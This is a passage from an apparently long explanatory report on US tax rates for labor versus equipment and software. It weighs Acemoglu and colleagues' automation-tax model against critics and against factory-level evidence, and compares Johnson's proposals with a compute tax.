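| e | Tax rate on dividends and capital gains, averaged over all shareholders | About 12 to 15% |

The left side is the return the machine has to earn divided by the return investors keep. If the machine has to earn 5 percent for investors to keep 4 percent, the ratio is 1.25 and T is 20 percent. For the $1,000 machine, r is 10 percent, d is 100 percent and c is 21 percent. This calculation leaves out shareholders' taxes for now. With immediate deduction, a is 1, the bracket is 11 − 10 = 1 and T is zero. If the deduction comes a year later, it is worth only $909 today, so a is 0.909, the bracket is about 1.27 and T is 21 percent, as before.

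With full immediate deduction, then, the corporate tax drops out and only the shareholders' own tax, e, remains. For a machine that a corporation buys with borrowed money, T is roughly the lenders' tax rate minus the corporate rate. Using the paper's figures, that is 16.8 minus 17.5 percent, or slightly below zero. Partnerships and other businesses whose owners pay the tax themselves have separate formulas, which give a rate of zero for a machine bought with the owners' own money. The published rate for equipment or software is an average over all these cases, weighted by how much each kind of business invests.

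### How the rate fell from 20 percent to 5 percent

The tax rate on labor has stayed near 25 percent for decades. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s, and to 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. (Acemoglu put the average for the 1980s and 1990s lower, at around 15 percent, in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*.) Roughly half of the fall came from larger early deductions. The rest came from lower taxes on profits and on people's capital income, and from businesses changing their legal form to avoid the corporate tax. Corporations that pay this tax earned 93 percent of corporate profits in 1980 and 61 percent in 2018.

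The early deductions are mostly bonus depreciation, a rule that lets firms deduct part or all of the cost of equipment and software in the first year. Without it, a firm spreads the deduction over several years. For a machine with an official life of ten years, the firm can deduct 10 percent of the cost in the first year, 18 percent in the second and 14.4 percent in the third. A 50 percent bonus raises the first year's deduction to 55 percent, the bonus plus 10 percent of the remaining cost.

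Congress introduced the bonus as a temporary stimulus and kept changing it:

| Period | First-year bonus |
|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 30% |
| 2004 | 50% |
| 2008–2017 | 50%, except for 100% from September 2010 to the end of 2011 |
| 2018–2022 | 100% |
| 2023 | 80% |
| 2024 | 60% |
| 2025, before that year's tax law | 40% |
| Since the 2025 tax law | 100%, with no end date |

The 2017 law permanently cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent but made bonus depreciation temporary, as the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) explains. The bonus would have shrunk to 20 percent in 2026 and ended in 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 restored it permanently. That law also lets firms deduct the full cost of factory buildings immediately, which they could not do before, and again lets them deduct research costs immediately instead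 of over five years.

Firms have an incentive to make as much of their spending qualify as possible. Eric Zwick, one of two economists who commented on the paper when it appeared, describes a consulting trade, with its own professional society and code of ethics, that relabels parts of new buildings as short-lived equipment.

### Estimates since 2020

The 5 percent figure was out of date for a while, because the tax on machines rose as the bonus shrank after 2022. The US Treasury (2024) calculated a rate for corporate equipment of 15.0 percent in 2025, 18.3 percent in 2026 and 22.0 percent from 2027, when the bonus was due to end. If Congress had done nothing, the 2027 rate would have been 3.5 points below the 25.5 percent on labor. The two rates come from different models, but they suggest that most of the gap depends on this one deduction.

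Congress passed a law in 2025 that closed off that possibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) compares tax rates on corporate investments before and after the new law. The last two columns split the new rate by how the company finances the investment.

| Corporate investment | Before the 2025 law | After it | After it, money from shareholders | After it, money from lenders |
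|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | 9.3% | −21.2% |
| Off-the-shelf software | 20.2% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Commercial buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.8% | 2.8% |

These effective rates measure the same thing as those of Acemoglu and colleagues, since both studies compare the return an investment must earn before tax with the return savers keep. The newer estimates for equipment and software are below 5 percent, so the MIT Stone Center's figure is, if anything, too high under current law. This is not true of commercial buildings, but nobody in this debate argues that the tax code favors buildings over workers.

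The two government models give different figures for equipment in 2025 under the old law, 15.0 percent in one and 10.8 percent in the other. One likely reason is that the Congressional Research Service assumes most of the interest lenders receive escapes tax, whereas the US Treasury treats about half of it as fully taxable. A company's interest deduction reduces the combined tax of the company and its lender by more if the lender pays no tax on that interest.

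The Congressional Budget Office's 2014 estimate was also higher than that of Acemoglu and colleagues. The office left out bonus depreciation because Congress might not extend it, but that reason no longer applies.

All these rates are for the United States, and a country with lower payroll taxes or slower deductions could have a much smaller gap. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, Brollo and colleagues (2024) discuss how governments could use taxes and spending to steer the technology and soften its effects on workers. They find the outlook so uncertain that they advise preparing for both business as usual and severe disruption. In IMF slides on the same subject, Dabla-Norris asks whether tax systems are suited to a world of generative AI.

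### Disputed facts

Some critics say the estimate is factually wrong. Bonus depreciation changes when a firm takes its deductions but not how much it deducts in total, so some of the tax a firm avoids this year comes due later. Acemoglu and colleagues take the corporate tax rate c from the taxes that companies actually paid in each year. Zwick worried that they were therefore counting some postponed tax as tax that companies will never pay. He pointed out that official forecasters expected the deductions in the 2017 law to cost less than a tenth as much over ten years as the cut in the corporate rate. Michel goes further and attributes the low figure largely to a failure to account for timing.

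Zwick's concern is reasonable for the 2010s, when the bonus was mostly 50 percent and c affected the result. Once firms deduct the full cost of a machine immediately, c no longer matters for machines financed by shareholders, and a mistakenly low c would overstate the effective rate on machines financed by lenders. Michel's explanation does not fit the later figure, because the formula accounts for timing through a, the value today of deductions over the machine's whole life. The Congressional Research Service applies the 21 percent statutory rate over the life of each investment, rather than using taxes paid in a single year, and still arrives at 3.3 and 1.8 percent.

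Taxes on investors are a more serious reason for doubt. Michel notes that a corporation pays 21 percent on its profits and that shareholders then pay up to 23.8 percent on what remains, for a combined top rate of about 40 percent. That rate applies to a very profitable company with rich shareholders. But immediate deduction cancels the 21 percent tax on a machine that only just pays for itself, and many shareholders do not pay the 23.8 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that US households directly owned only 37 percent of corporate shares in 2018, and they assume that the other 63 percent, held in funds and retirement accounts, bears no further tax.

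The US Treasury treats only about 31 percent of new saving in corporate shares as exempt or deferred. Using that assumption would nearly double both the shareholder tax e in the formula and the tax on machines that corporations buy with shareholders' money. This could raise the 5 percent figure by several points. Other simplifications in the paper bias the estimate upward. For example, it ignores that shareholders can put off tax on a gain until they sell, which reduces the effective tax rate. Even so, the highest recent figure for equipment under full deduction is the 9.3 percent in the table, for machines paid for entirely by shareholders. That is well below 25.5 percent, and below the 17 percent that Michel cites as the average federal tax on labor.

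The largest factual dispute is over who bears the payroll tax. ITIF's *How MIT’s “Work of the Future” Project Gets It Wrong* (2020), a reply to a shorter policy brief by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, argues that employers recover their half of the tax by paying lower wages. If so, the tax does not make a worker more expensive than a machine. Michel agrees, although he calls the employer's half the only significant remaining difference in how the tax code treats workers and machines.

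An example Acemoglu gave to MIT News shows why it matters whether employers or workers bear the payroll tax. Ten workers earn $95,000 each, or $950,000 in total, and software that does the same work costs $1 million. Without taxes, the firm keeps the workers. The employer's payroll tax of 7.65 percent adds $72,675, which raises the cost of the workers to $1,022,675 and makes the software cheaper. But if salaries would have been higher by the amount of the tax had it not existed, the workers would cost $1,022,675 with or without the tax, and the firm would buy the software in both cases.

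Which view is closer to the truth depends on how people respond to lower take-home pay. If they keep working as much as before, wages can fall by the full amount of the tax. If some stop working or work fewer hours, employers have to pay more to keep them and so bear part of the tax. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a sizable response, with people working 0.7 percent more when take-home pay rises by 1 percent. Lawrence Katz, the other economist who commented on the paper, accepted its tax rates but thought the true response might be smaller than any value in the paper. A smaller response would support ITIF on this point. But wages cannot fall below the legal minimum, so the employer's half of the tax does raise the cost of hiring at the bottom of the pay scale.

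The trend, at least since 2000, is less disputed. Zwick calls it relatively uncontroversial that the tax burden on capital has fallen. But he and ITIF both point out that firms received a generous tax credit for new equipment until Congress abolished it in 1986, and Zwick doubts that today's rules are much more favorable than those of the early 1980s. The claim that the code has become more biased toward machines is therefore better supported if the comparison starts in 2000 rather than 1981.

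### The right comparison

The remaining disagreements are about what to compare, so better data would not settle them. Suppose the firm in the earlier example spends its $1,000 on wages instead, for work that brings in $1,100 a year later. It deducts the wages at once, so they cost it $790 after tax. It keeps $869 of the proceeds, for a yield of 10 percent, the same as for the machine.

*Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson's reply for the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, concludes that full deduction merely treats machines and workers alike. Michel agrees and rejects the word "subsidy." Acemoglu and colleagues would accept the arithmetic, since their formula produces the same result. But they also count the taxes the worker pays on the $1,000. The worker takes home about $745 of it, while the machine's owner keeps the whole 10 percent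 return.

Michel answers that the owner's money has usually been taxed already. Someone who earns $1,000, pays $255 in tax and invests the other $745 has paid the same tax as someone who spends the $745. A further tax on the return would penalize the investor for waiting to spend. The people who built the machine also paid tax on their wages. By this standard, a rate of zero on ordinary returns is neutral, and 5 percent is slightly too high.

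That standard concerns the choice between spending now and spending later, while Acemoglu and colleagues are interested in how many people work. If a machine replaces someone who then stays out of work, the government loses that person's taxes and may have to pay benefits, but the firm counts neither cost when deciding whether to buy the machine. Full deduction can be neutral toward saving and still leave a tax system that collects far more when a person does the job. Calling the tax code "neutral" or "biased" is therefore of little use without saying whether the claim is about saving or employment.

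Watson also makes a comparison with work by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that taxes on capital were higher than taxes on labor during the 20th century and only slightly lower in 2018. These are average rates. The average rate on capital is all the tax on capital income in a year as a share of that income, so it includes tax on the profits of old investments and of very successful ones. The low rates in this section are marginal rates, which apply to a new investment that only just pays for itself. Watson draws this distinction too, and agrees that full deduction lowers the marginal rate to zero.

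A more profitable machine shows why the two can differ so much. If the $1,000 machine returns $1,300, the government gives up $210 now and collects $273 a year later. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that $273 is worth $248 today, so the government gains $38. This is 21 percent of the machine's profit above the ordinary 10 percent return, also in today's money. Economists call this extra profit a supernormal return, and both Watson and Michel want to tax it. Michel argues that the existing tax on profits would already capture a share of any very large gains from AI.

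The marginal tax rate is a better guide to automation decisions than the average rate, because taxes can only change decisions that are already close. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) likewise warns that average rates can mislead about the tax on prospective investments. So-so automation consists, almost by definition, of machines that barely pay for themselves, and such machines owe almost no tax when their cost is fully deductible.

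Taxing machines and workers at equal rates might not be the right goal. ITIF argues that a firm's investment in machinery also benefits other companies, so the tax code should favor such investment. James Poterba, an economist who took part in the Brookings discussion, raised the same possibility and added that low taxes on software might make up for weak patent protection, but he had no numbers for either effect. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude instead that labor should be taxed at the lower rate, because problems in the labor market already keep employment too low. Zwick replied that their model leaves out the problems in capital markets.

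The 25.5 and 5 percent rates are also hard to compare because they are shares of different things. The tax on labor is a share of the entire cost of employing someone. The tax on a machine is a share of only the yearly return on the money invested in it, which for software is small next to the value it loses each year. If software is taxed at the 17.5 percent corporate rate and slower deductions are worth a tenth less than immediate ones, switching to slower deductions raises the effective tax rate in the formula from zero to about 12 percent before shareholders' taxes, but raises the yearly cost of using the software by only about 2 percent. This is why Zwick can describe bonus depreciation as a fairly small subsidy when interest rates are low, while Acemoglu and colleagues credit it with half of a large fall in the tax rate. The Congressional Research Service finds that the 2025 law lowered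 the cost of using business assets by a similar amount, 2.3 percent on average.

The ten workers in the first section's call center earn $500,000, and a 25.5 percent tax on that is $127,500. The firm that replaces them deducts its $300,000 AI bill just as it deducted their wages, so bonus depreciation matters only to the data-center operator. The operator earns $32,000 a year on its chips and buildings. A 5 percent tax on that return is $1,600, and a 25.5 percent tax would be $8,160. If the operator passed on the whole difference, the AI bill would rise by $6,560, or about 2 percent.

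## How the tax gap affects automation and jobs

When a machine is far cheaper or far more expensive than a worker, a firm makes the same choice whatever the tax rates are, so a gap between two tax rates does not prove that jobs are lost. Acemoglu and colleagues built a model of how firms choose between people and machines, and used it to estimate how much the US tax system reduces employment and which taxes would do better. The evidence hardest to reconcile with their conclusion comes from American factories, which hired more people when the tax on their equipment fell.

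### How taxes move the line between people and machines

The model treats all production as a list of tasks, ordered from those at which machines do best compared with people to those at which machines do worst. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, so machines do every task up to a single threshold on the list and people do the rest.

Suppose an insurance office pays $30 for an hour of a worker's time, including taxes. The second column of the table shows what a machine would cost to do the same amount of work, and the other columns show which one the office would choose.

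| Task | Cost of the machine | Under existing taxes | If a payroll tax cut lowers the worker's cost to $27 | If a tax break makes all machines a fifth cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending renewal notices | $6 | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Entering data from forms | $18 | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Answering routine questions | $28 | Machine | Person | Machine |
| Assessing ordinary claims | $36 | Person | Person | Machine |
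| Inspecting a flooded house | $150 | Person | Person | Person |

Taxes affect who does a task only if it is near the threshold. But the tax break for machines also makes the notices and the data entry cheaper. The office can then charge less for its policies and sell more of them, so it needs more people to inspect houses. In the model, cheaper machines raise employment when they do tasks that machines already did, and lower it when they take over new ones.

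The size of the effect depends on how far the threshold moves. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that, with a fixed threshold, firms use about 5 percent more machinery per worker when labor becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to machines. If the threshold can move, the increase is about 12 to 15 percent. They base this range on an international study by the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, in which a 10 percent fall in the cost of using capital eventually lowers the labor share by 0.83 to 1.67 percentage points. At that rate, the 2025 tax law, which made business assets about 2.3 percent cheaper to use, would lower the labor share by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

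### The best tax rates in the model

Acemoglu and colleagues look for the taxes that would make households as well off as possible while raising the same revenue. A tax does less damage when people respond to it less, so the government should tax work or saving more heavily, depending on which responds less. In the model, the two respond about equally. People work 0.7 percent more for each extra 1 percent of take-home pay, and capital eventually grows by 0.65 percent for each 1 percent rise in the return that savers keep.

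The main difference between labor and capital in the model is a wage premium like the one described earlier. Most studies find that people who permanently lose their jobs earn 5 to 25 percent less afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues use the midpoint, 15 percent, as the amount by which pay exceeds what workers would give up by working. (Acemoglu and Restrepo's later estimate of 35 percent is for jobs lost to automation.) Because of this premium, too few people would have jobs even without taxes, and the government can partly correct this by taxing labor less.

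The best rates follow from two formulas:

K/(1 − K) = m/0.65

L/(1 − L) = m/0.7 − 0.15 × (1 − m)

K is the tax rate on capital and L is the tax rate on labor. The number m is between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of revenue the government needs. When m is about 0.236, the formulas give the published rates of 26.65 percent on capital and 18.22 percent on labor. Without the 15 percent premium, both rates would be close to 21 percent.

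The next table compares these taxes with those of the 2010s and with three reforms that include an automation tax. For the reforms, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that politics or the fear of driving capital abroad rules out the best rates.

| | Taxes of the 2010s | Best taxes | Automation tax only | Automation tax and lower capital tax | Automation tax and lower labor tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
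| Tax on labor | 25.5% | 18.22% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.89% |
| Tax on capital | 10% | 26.65% | 10% | 8.39% | 10% |
| Automation tax | None | None | 10.15% | 12.9% | 13.07% |
| Change in employment | – | +4.02% | +1.14% | +1.59% | +1.96% |
| Change in labor share, in percentage points | – | +0.78 | +1.93 | +2.44 | +2.54 |
| Change in net output | – | +0.44% | −0.10% | +0.16% | +0.20% |
| Gain in well-being, as a share of consumption | – | 0.38% | 0.09% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

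Employment in the model means total hours of work. Most of the 4.02 percent gain under the best taxes comes from the lower tax on labor, which raises take-home pay and makes people want to work more. The best taxes reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for the automation tax alone, but they raise employment three and a half times as much.

The automation tax raises the labor share by 1.93 percentage points, compared with 0.78 under the best taxes. The best taxes make all machines more expensive, including those that firms can't easily do without, such as the machines that send renewal notices. Firms end up spending more on these machines, which limits the rise in the labor share.

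For a household that spends $50,000 a year, the gain in well-being is worth $190 under the best taxes and $45 under the automation tax alone. These amounts are small compared with the gains in employment because people who work more also give up free time.

The MIT Stone Center says that moving away from the current tax system would raise employment by 4 percent, and it puts the current tax on equipment and software at 5 percent. But the 4 percent estimate starts from the 10 percent tax rate of the 2010s. The tax gap is wider today, so the possible gain is probably larger, though the model's published results do not include an estimate based on today's rate.

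An earlier research brief by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo and their March 2020 conference draft, *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, both give the gain in employment as 5.85 percent rather than 4.02 percent. The difference is probably due to a change in how they modeled capital. In the draft, machines don't wear out, and the government can tax everything capital earns, which is 40 percent of all income. The final version subtracts depreciation, which leaves only 26 percent. A higher tax on capital then raises less money and pays for a smaller cut in the tax on labor, 7.3 percentage points instead of 9.8. The 4.02 percent figure is therefore the one to use.

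### How strongly savers respond to tax

The case for taxing capital more depends heavily on the 0.65 in the first formula. If savers respond more strongly than this figure assumes, a tax on capital reduces the amount of machinery in the economy by more, which makes workers less productive. Under the same two formulas, the 2010s tax rates of 10 percent on capital and 25.5 percent on labor would have been right if the figure were about 2.8. At about 5.9, even a 5 percent tax on capital would be right, and above that the United States would be taxing machines too much.

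Zwick considers 0.65 nonstandard and cites a study of the first round of bonus depreciation that puts the response between 6 and 14. Katz adds that capital moves easily between countries, which would make its supply to the United States more responsive. Robert Hall, another economist at the Brookings discussion, points out that wealthy people supply most of the capital, so economists can learn little from the typical household's behavior.

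Acemoglu replied that these critics were confusing firms with the whole economy. A single firm can raise as much money as it likes at the going rate, but the country can only invest more if people save more or foreigners lend more. The 0.65 comes from research on how savers responded when Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia changed their taxes on wealth. A 1 percent change in the return savers kept altered their wealth by 0.2 to 0.65 percent over four to eight years. For very wealthy Danes, the projected long-run response is 1.15, or 1.9 if investments earn 7 percent a year.

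The estimates of 6 to 14 are probably too high for this purpose, because they come from a temporary tax break that encouraged firms to buy sooner. All of the estimates for savers are below 2.8, so the conclusion that the tax code was biased against labor in the 2010s holds under all of them. The size of the gain is less certain. When Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that capital markets had a 15 percent distortion, matching the one in the labor market, the gains in employment and well-being fell by about half. Katz also notes that American workers have lost bargaining power in recent decades, which would have reduced the wage premium and weakened the case for taxing labor less than capital.

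### One firm under a 10.15 percent automation tax

Under the automation tax of 10.15 percent, a firm would automate a task only if the machine lowered its cost by more than 10.15 percent. The insurance office pays $30 for an hour of work, so the machine would have to cost less than $26.96. The $28 machine that answers routine questions saves only 7 percent, so the office would keep a person for that task. The office would still use the $18 machine that enters data, which saves 40 percent.

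The tax would not apply to the data-entry machine, because it covers only tasks beyond the new threshold. It is just high enough to keep firms from automating those tasks, so in the model nobody pays it. The extra revenue comes from taxes paid by people who would otherwise not have worked. The call center described earlier saves more than 40 percent by switching to AI, so it could still switch without paying this version of the tax.

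Blocking the least profitable machines costs little because they save little. If the machine for routine questions cost $29.99 an hour, the office would lose one cent an hour by doing without it. Suppose the person who keeps the job would not have worked otherwise. The office pays $30 an hour, and the worker takes home about $22.35 after tax. That includes a 15 percent premium, so the worker would have accepted about $19. Society avoids the $29.99 cost of the machine and uses only about $19 worth of the worker's time.

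This does not justify a tax of more than 30 percent, because many of the people who keep their tasks would otherwise have found other work, and society gains much less by keeping them where they are. In one of the model's calculations, moving the threshold by 4.1 percent spares 3.3 percent of workers from displacement. The automation tax moves it almost as far but raises total employment by only 1.14 percent.

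If the government can't lower the tax on labor, the best policy in the model combines the automation tax with a small cut in the general tax on capital, from 10 to 8.39 percent. The cut encourages firms to use more machines in tasks that machines should do, which creates work for people in the remaining tasks. A broad tax on computing would raise the cost of those machines too.

Katz doubts that a tax authority could target tasks in this way. Existing tax rules can distinguish software from buildings, but one program may help workers while another replaces them. Firms would also relabel their purchases to avoid the tax. Acemoglu conceded in the discussion that the practicality of the automation tax needed more thought. He said the government could still reduce the subsidy to capital and cut payroll taxes if the automation tax proved impractical.

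A small cost saving today can also lead to a much larger one later. Katz gives the example of self-driving trucks, which might at first replace long-haul drivers while saving little money, the kind of automation the tax is meant to prevent. Later they might make transport so cheap that fresh food and craft goods could reach distant markets, creating jobs in local delivery and logistics. Foreign competition is another problem, because a factory that forgoes a small saving may lose customers to one abroad. Katz cites a French study in which automation raised employment in industries that faced international competition, but not in others.

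### The cost of a job

Congress justified many of its tax cuts for business investment by saying they would create jobs. In the model, the cuts create some jobs, but at a high cost. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the actual cuts since 2000 with other reforms that would have cost the government 10.49 percent of its 2000 revenue, the same amount as the cuts up to the mid-2010s.

| Reform, starting from the taxes of 2000 | Change in employment | Revenue lost per additional job |
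|---|---|---|
| Actual capital tax cuts to the mid-2010s (from 20% to 10%) | +1.01% | $162,851 |
| The same cuts plus the 2017 tax law (to 5%) | +1.47% | $169,857 |
| Payroll tax cut (labor tax from 25.5% to 21.09%) | +3.56% | $45,954 |
| Capital tax cut to 8.58% with an 11.42% automation tax | +2.43% | $67,316 |
| Best taxes (26.65% on capital, 18.22% on labor) | +5.06% | $32,378 |

The tax cut in the second row is larger than the others and reduces revenue by 16 percent. The jobs added by the 2017 law alone cost nearly $190,000 each, based on the difference between the first two rows.

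A payroll tax cut creates jobs at less than a third of the cost of a capital tax cut because it raises take-home pay directly and also discourages automation. A capital tax cut loses part of its effect when firms use the savings to automate more tasks. Adding an automation tax prevents this, so the fourth reform, which combines the two, creates more than twice as many jobs as the first for the same money.

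The first two rows also show that tax breaks for machines raise employment in the model, but by less than other uses of the same money could. If the government had paid for its capital tax cuts by raising payroll taxes, the model implies that employment would have fallen by roughly 2.5 percent. The capital tax cuts would have raised it by 1.01 percent, and the equally large payroll tax increase would have lowered it by 3.56 percent.

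### Factories that received the tax break

None of these results comes from observing how firms respond to taxes. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told the Brookings meeting that he was disappointed not to see more direct evidence. He said that tax rates differ between countries, industries and types of equipment, and that firms facing different rates should therefore choose different technologies.

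Bonus depreciation allows such a comparison because it is worth more to some industries than to others. A firm that would otherwise deduct the cost of its equipment over many years gains more from deducting it early. The official schedules depend mainly on what the equipment is used for. A machine for cutting timber has a five-year schedule, while one for making wood pulp has a seven-year schedule, even if the two machines are similar.

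Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, used these differences to study American factories from 1997 to 2011 with confidential census records. They compared the third of factories that gained most from bonus depreciation with the other two-thirds. By 2011, the favored factories had changed as follows, relative to the rest:

| | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Yearly investment | +15.8% |
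| Stock of capital | +7.8% |
| Total employment | +9.5% |
| Production workers | +11.5% |
| Other workers | +8.1% |
| Average earnings per worker | −2.7% |

Employment at the factories favored by the tax break grew slightly faster than capital, and it grew most among production workers, who operate the machines. If the tax break had led factories to replace people with machines, employment should have grown more slowly than capital or even fallen. Productivity did not rise. Average earnings fell entirely because the favored factories hired more young and less educated workers, more women, and more Black and Hispanic workers.

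Curtis and colleagues separate two ways that cheaper equipment can change employment. A factory can replace workers with machines, or its lower costs can lead it to produce more and use more of everything. They estimate that the increase in production accounts for 90 percent of the effect on production workers. The remaining 10 percent is also positive, which means that machines and production workers were complements, so having more of one increased factories' demand for the other.

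The two groups of factories had followed similar paths before the tax break began, which makes it less likely that something else caused the difference. The effect was larger for equipment, which qualified for the tax break, than for buildings, which generally did not. It remained after accounting for other trends, including Chinese imports and the spread of robots.

The tax break made equipment only about 2.5 percent cheaper on average, yet the favored factories used about 10 percent more of all inputs, a surprisingly large response. Curtis and colleagues think the real benefit was larger, because an early deduction works like an interest-free loan from the government, which is especially valuable to a firm that struggles to borrow. If so, some of the new jobs came from easier access to cash, and taxing the machines of a company with plenty of cash might affect employment much less.

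The study also covers machines that differ from AI. Most of what factories bought in that period was ordinary machinery that needed an operator, and robots made up less than 0.3 percent of equipment investment worldwide. An AI service that answers customers' questions does not need an operator for each conversation.

### Why a growing firm does not settle the national question

Employment can rise at firms that automate and still fall in the economy as a whole. Suppose two factories each employ 100 people and make 500 chairs a month. One buys machines that reduce the labor needed for each chair by a fifth. It lowers its price and takes half of the other factory's customers. It now makes 750 chairs with 120 workers, while its rival makes 250 chairs with 50. Together they employ 170 people instead of 200. Curtis and colleagues cite research suggesting that industrial robots have had this effect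 on some local labor markets.

Their own study is less vulnerable to this problem than most. The tax break favors whole industries, so both chair factories would be in the favored group, and the loss of 30 jobs would appear in the results. Curtis and colleagues also found similar effects in industry-wide data, which include factories that opened or closed.

But a favored industry can also grow at the expense of other industries. It can hire their workers without raising pay much, while the country as a whole can add workers only if more people are willing to work or fewer are unemployed. The favored industry also doesn't have to make up the lost tax revenue, which the US Treasury expected to reach $285 billion over ten years for the 2017 version of bonus depreciation. A comparison between industries misses such costs when they fall on everyone alike. So a relative gain of 9.5 percent in favored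 factories could be compatible with a national gain of 1 percent, or with a national loss if the government raises payroll taxes to pay for the tax break.

Evidence from whole counties has the same limit. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, who also worked on the factory study. It compared counties whose industries gained more from bonus depreciation with counties whose industries gained less. Investment was 3.3 percent higher and employment 2 percent higher in the counties that gained more, while wages did not change. An earlier version of the county study suggests that substituting capital for labor became easier for firms over time, which fits the task model better than the factory results do.

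These studies do not refute the model, which also predicts that tax breaks for equipment increase employment, but they undermine the claim that these breaks mainly cause firms to replace workers. In the model, the capital tax cuts up to the mid-2010s increased capital by 5.64 percent and employment by only 1.01 percent, whereas in the favored factories the two grew at nearly the same rate. Competition for workers across the economy could explain part of that difference, but not why production workers gained most.

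### Routine jobs

Total employment can also hide losses for particular workers. In *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, Tuzel and Zhang (2021) studied a different tax break, Section 179, which lets small firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, up to a limit. Between 2001 and 2011, the federal limit rose from $24,000 to $500,000. Some states adopted the higher limits for their own taxes and others did not, so Tuzel and Zhang could compare eligible small firms with larger, ineligible ones as states made the tax break more generous. They used detailed records of firms' occupations and computer purchases.

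When a state expanded the tax break, eligible firms immediately bought more equipment and increased their number of skilled workers. Within two years, they also had fewer employees doing routine tasks. These job gains and losses roughly canceled out, so total employment did not change significantly. In a 2018 draft, Tuzel and Zhang had already reported little change in total employment.

This is closer to what the task model predicts. Cheaper equipment displaced people from some tasks and raised demand for people in others, though not necessarily the same people. The kind of equipment may explain the contrast with the factory study, since a new machine tool needs an operator, while a computer can take over a clerk's filing and typing. Curtis and colleagues infer that bonus depreciation did not shift factories' spending toward information technology.

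The evidence on office computers is probably the more relevant of the two to a tax on computing. It suggests that cheaper computing changes which workers firms want more than how many they want. But the skilled employees those firms hired did work that the computers of the time could not do. Where AI can now do some of that work, firms have less reason to hire skilled workers as they cut routine jobs.

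## Johnson's earlier tax proposals compared with a compute tax

Johnson published several proposals on taxes and automation before May 2026, but none was a tax on computing power. He wanted the government to tax workers and machines at equal rates, and in 2023 he and Acemoglu opposed a tax on automation. His remark to the Wall Street Journal went further than his published work, so evidence for equal taxation does not necessarily support a compute tax.

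### What Johnson proposed from 2023 to 2026

Johnson and Acemoglu gave the most detailed version of the earlier tax proposals in their 2023 book, *Power and Progress*. They would first cut payroll taxes deeply or abolish them. Then they would modestly raise taxes on capital by ending generous depreciation allowances and the favorable treatment of private equity, and by raising the corporate income tax. They would also close the loopholes that let multinational companies shift profits abroad.

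Abolishing payroll taxes would close most of the gap. In the job with $90 of salary and $10 of benefits described earlier, it would lower the tax on labor from 26.3 to 12.5 percent, compared with about 5 percent on equipment. It would also cost the government well over $1 trillion a year in revenue.

Acemoglu and Johnson write that if a firm spends $100,000 on wages, it and its workers together owe $25,000 in payroll taxes, but if it spends the same amount on equipment, it owes less than $5,000. These figures overstate the tax gap. Payroll taxes alone come to about $15,000, and the 5 percent rate on equipment applies only to its yearly return, so a firm would owe about $400 a year on equipment that earns 8 percent.

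Acemoglu and Johnson write that they "do not support" automation taxes and that "preventing automation is not the objective." They think subsidies for technologies that help workers would be more effective. They also doubt that officials could tell automation apart from other uses of digital technology. A tax on the obvious cases, such as industrial robots, would miss the software that automates far more work. But they say governments may have to consider automation taxes if subsidies and other policies fail to redirect technology.

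They suggest using the labor share to decide what to subsidize, since automation almost always lowers it. Suppose a firm with $10 million of value added pays $6 million in wages, a labor share of 60 percent. It adopts a new tool, and value added rises to $12 million. If wages rise to $7.5 million, the share rises to 62.5 percent and the tool would qualify for a subsidy. If wages stay at $6 million, the share falls to 50 percent and the tool would not qualify.

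Johnson repeated the call for equal rates in shorter pieces. In the September 2023 policy memo *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson put it first among the five most important steps the federal government could take. In *Rebalancing AI* a few months later, Acemoglu and Johnson noted that many other countries also tax hiring more heavily than investment in algorithms.

The wording became more cautious over time. In the 2023 memo, the government "should aim" for equal marginal tax rates on hiring and on equipment and software, and this "will shift" firms toward technology that helps workers. In the February 2026 paper, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson use nearly the same sentences but write "could" in both places. *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), a one-page summary from The Hamilton Project, recommends only bringing the two rates "into closer alignment." These may just be editorial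 choices, but they don't suggest that Johnson was moving toward a tougher tax. In the February paper, he and his co-authors also write that nothing is "fundamentally" wrong with automation.

Johnson has supported one tax meant to change what technology companies do. In *Power and Progress*, he and Acemoglu propose taxing digital advertising to push online platforms toward other business models, such as subscriptions. They expect that the rate would have to be high and say that the purpose is not to raise revenue. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) compare the tax to excise taxes on products that damage health. They cite research suggesting that social media harms many active users, who would prefer that it didn't exist but stay for fear of missing out.

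Johnson does not object in principle to taxing something to reduce it. But the advertising tax applies to the revenue that he believes causes the harm. Computing power is less closely linked to job losses, because the same chips can replace a clerk or help one.

Johnson does not appear to have published an argument for a compute tax since May. In July 2026 he told Wong that, by default, AI would probably replace many people who do routine tasks, including early-career office workers. That is a reason for concern about the current path, but it doesn't favor one tax over another. In October, the MIT Stone Center, which he co-directs, was still arguing for equal treatment in the tax code. It called this step necessary but said other reforms were also needed, and it did not recommend a compute tax.

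### Equal taxation and deliberate slowing

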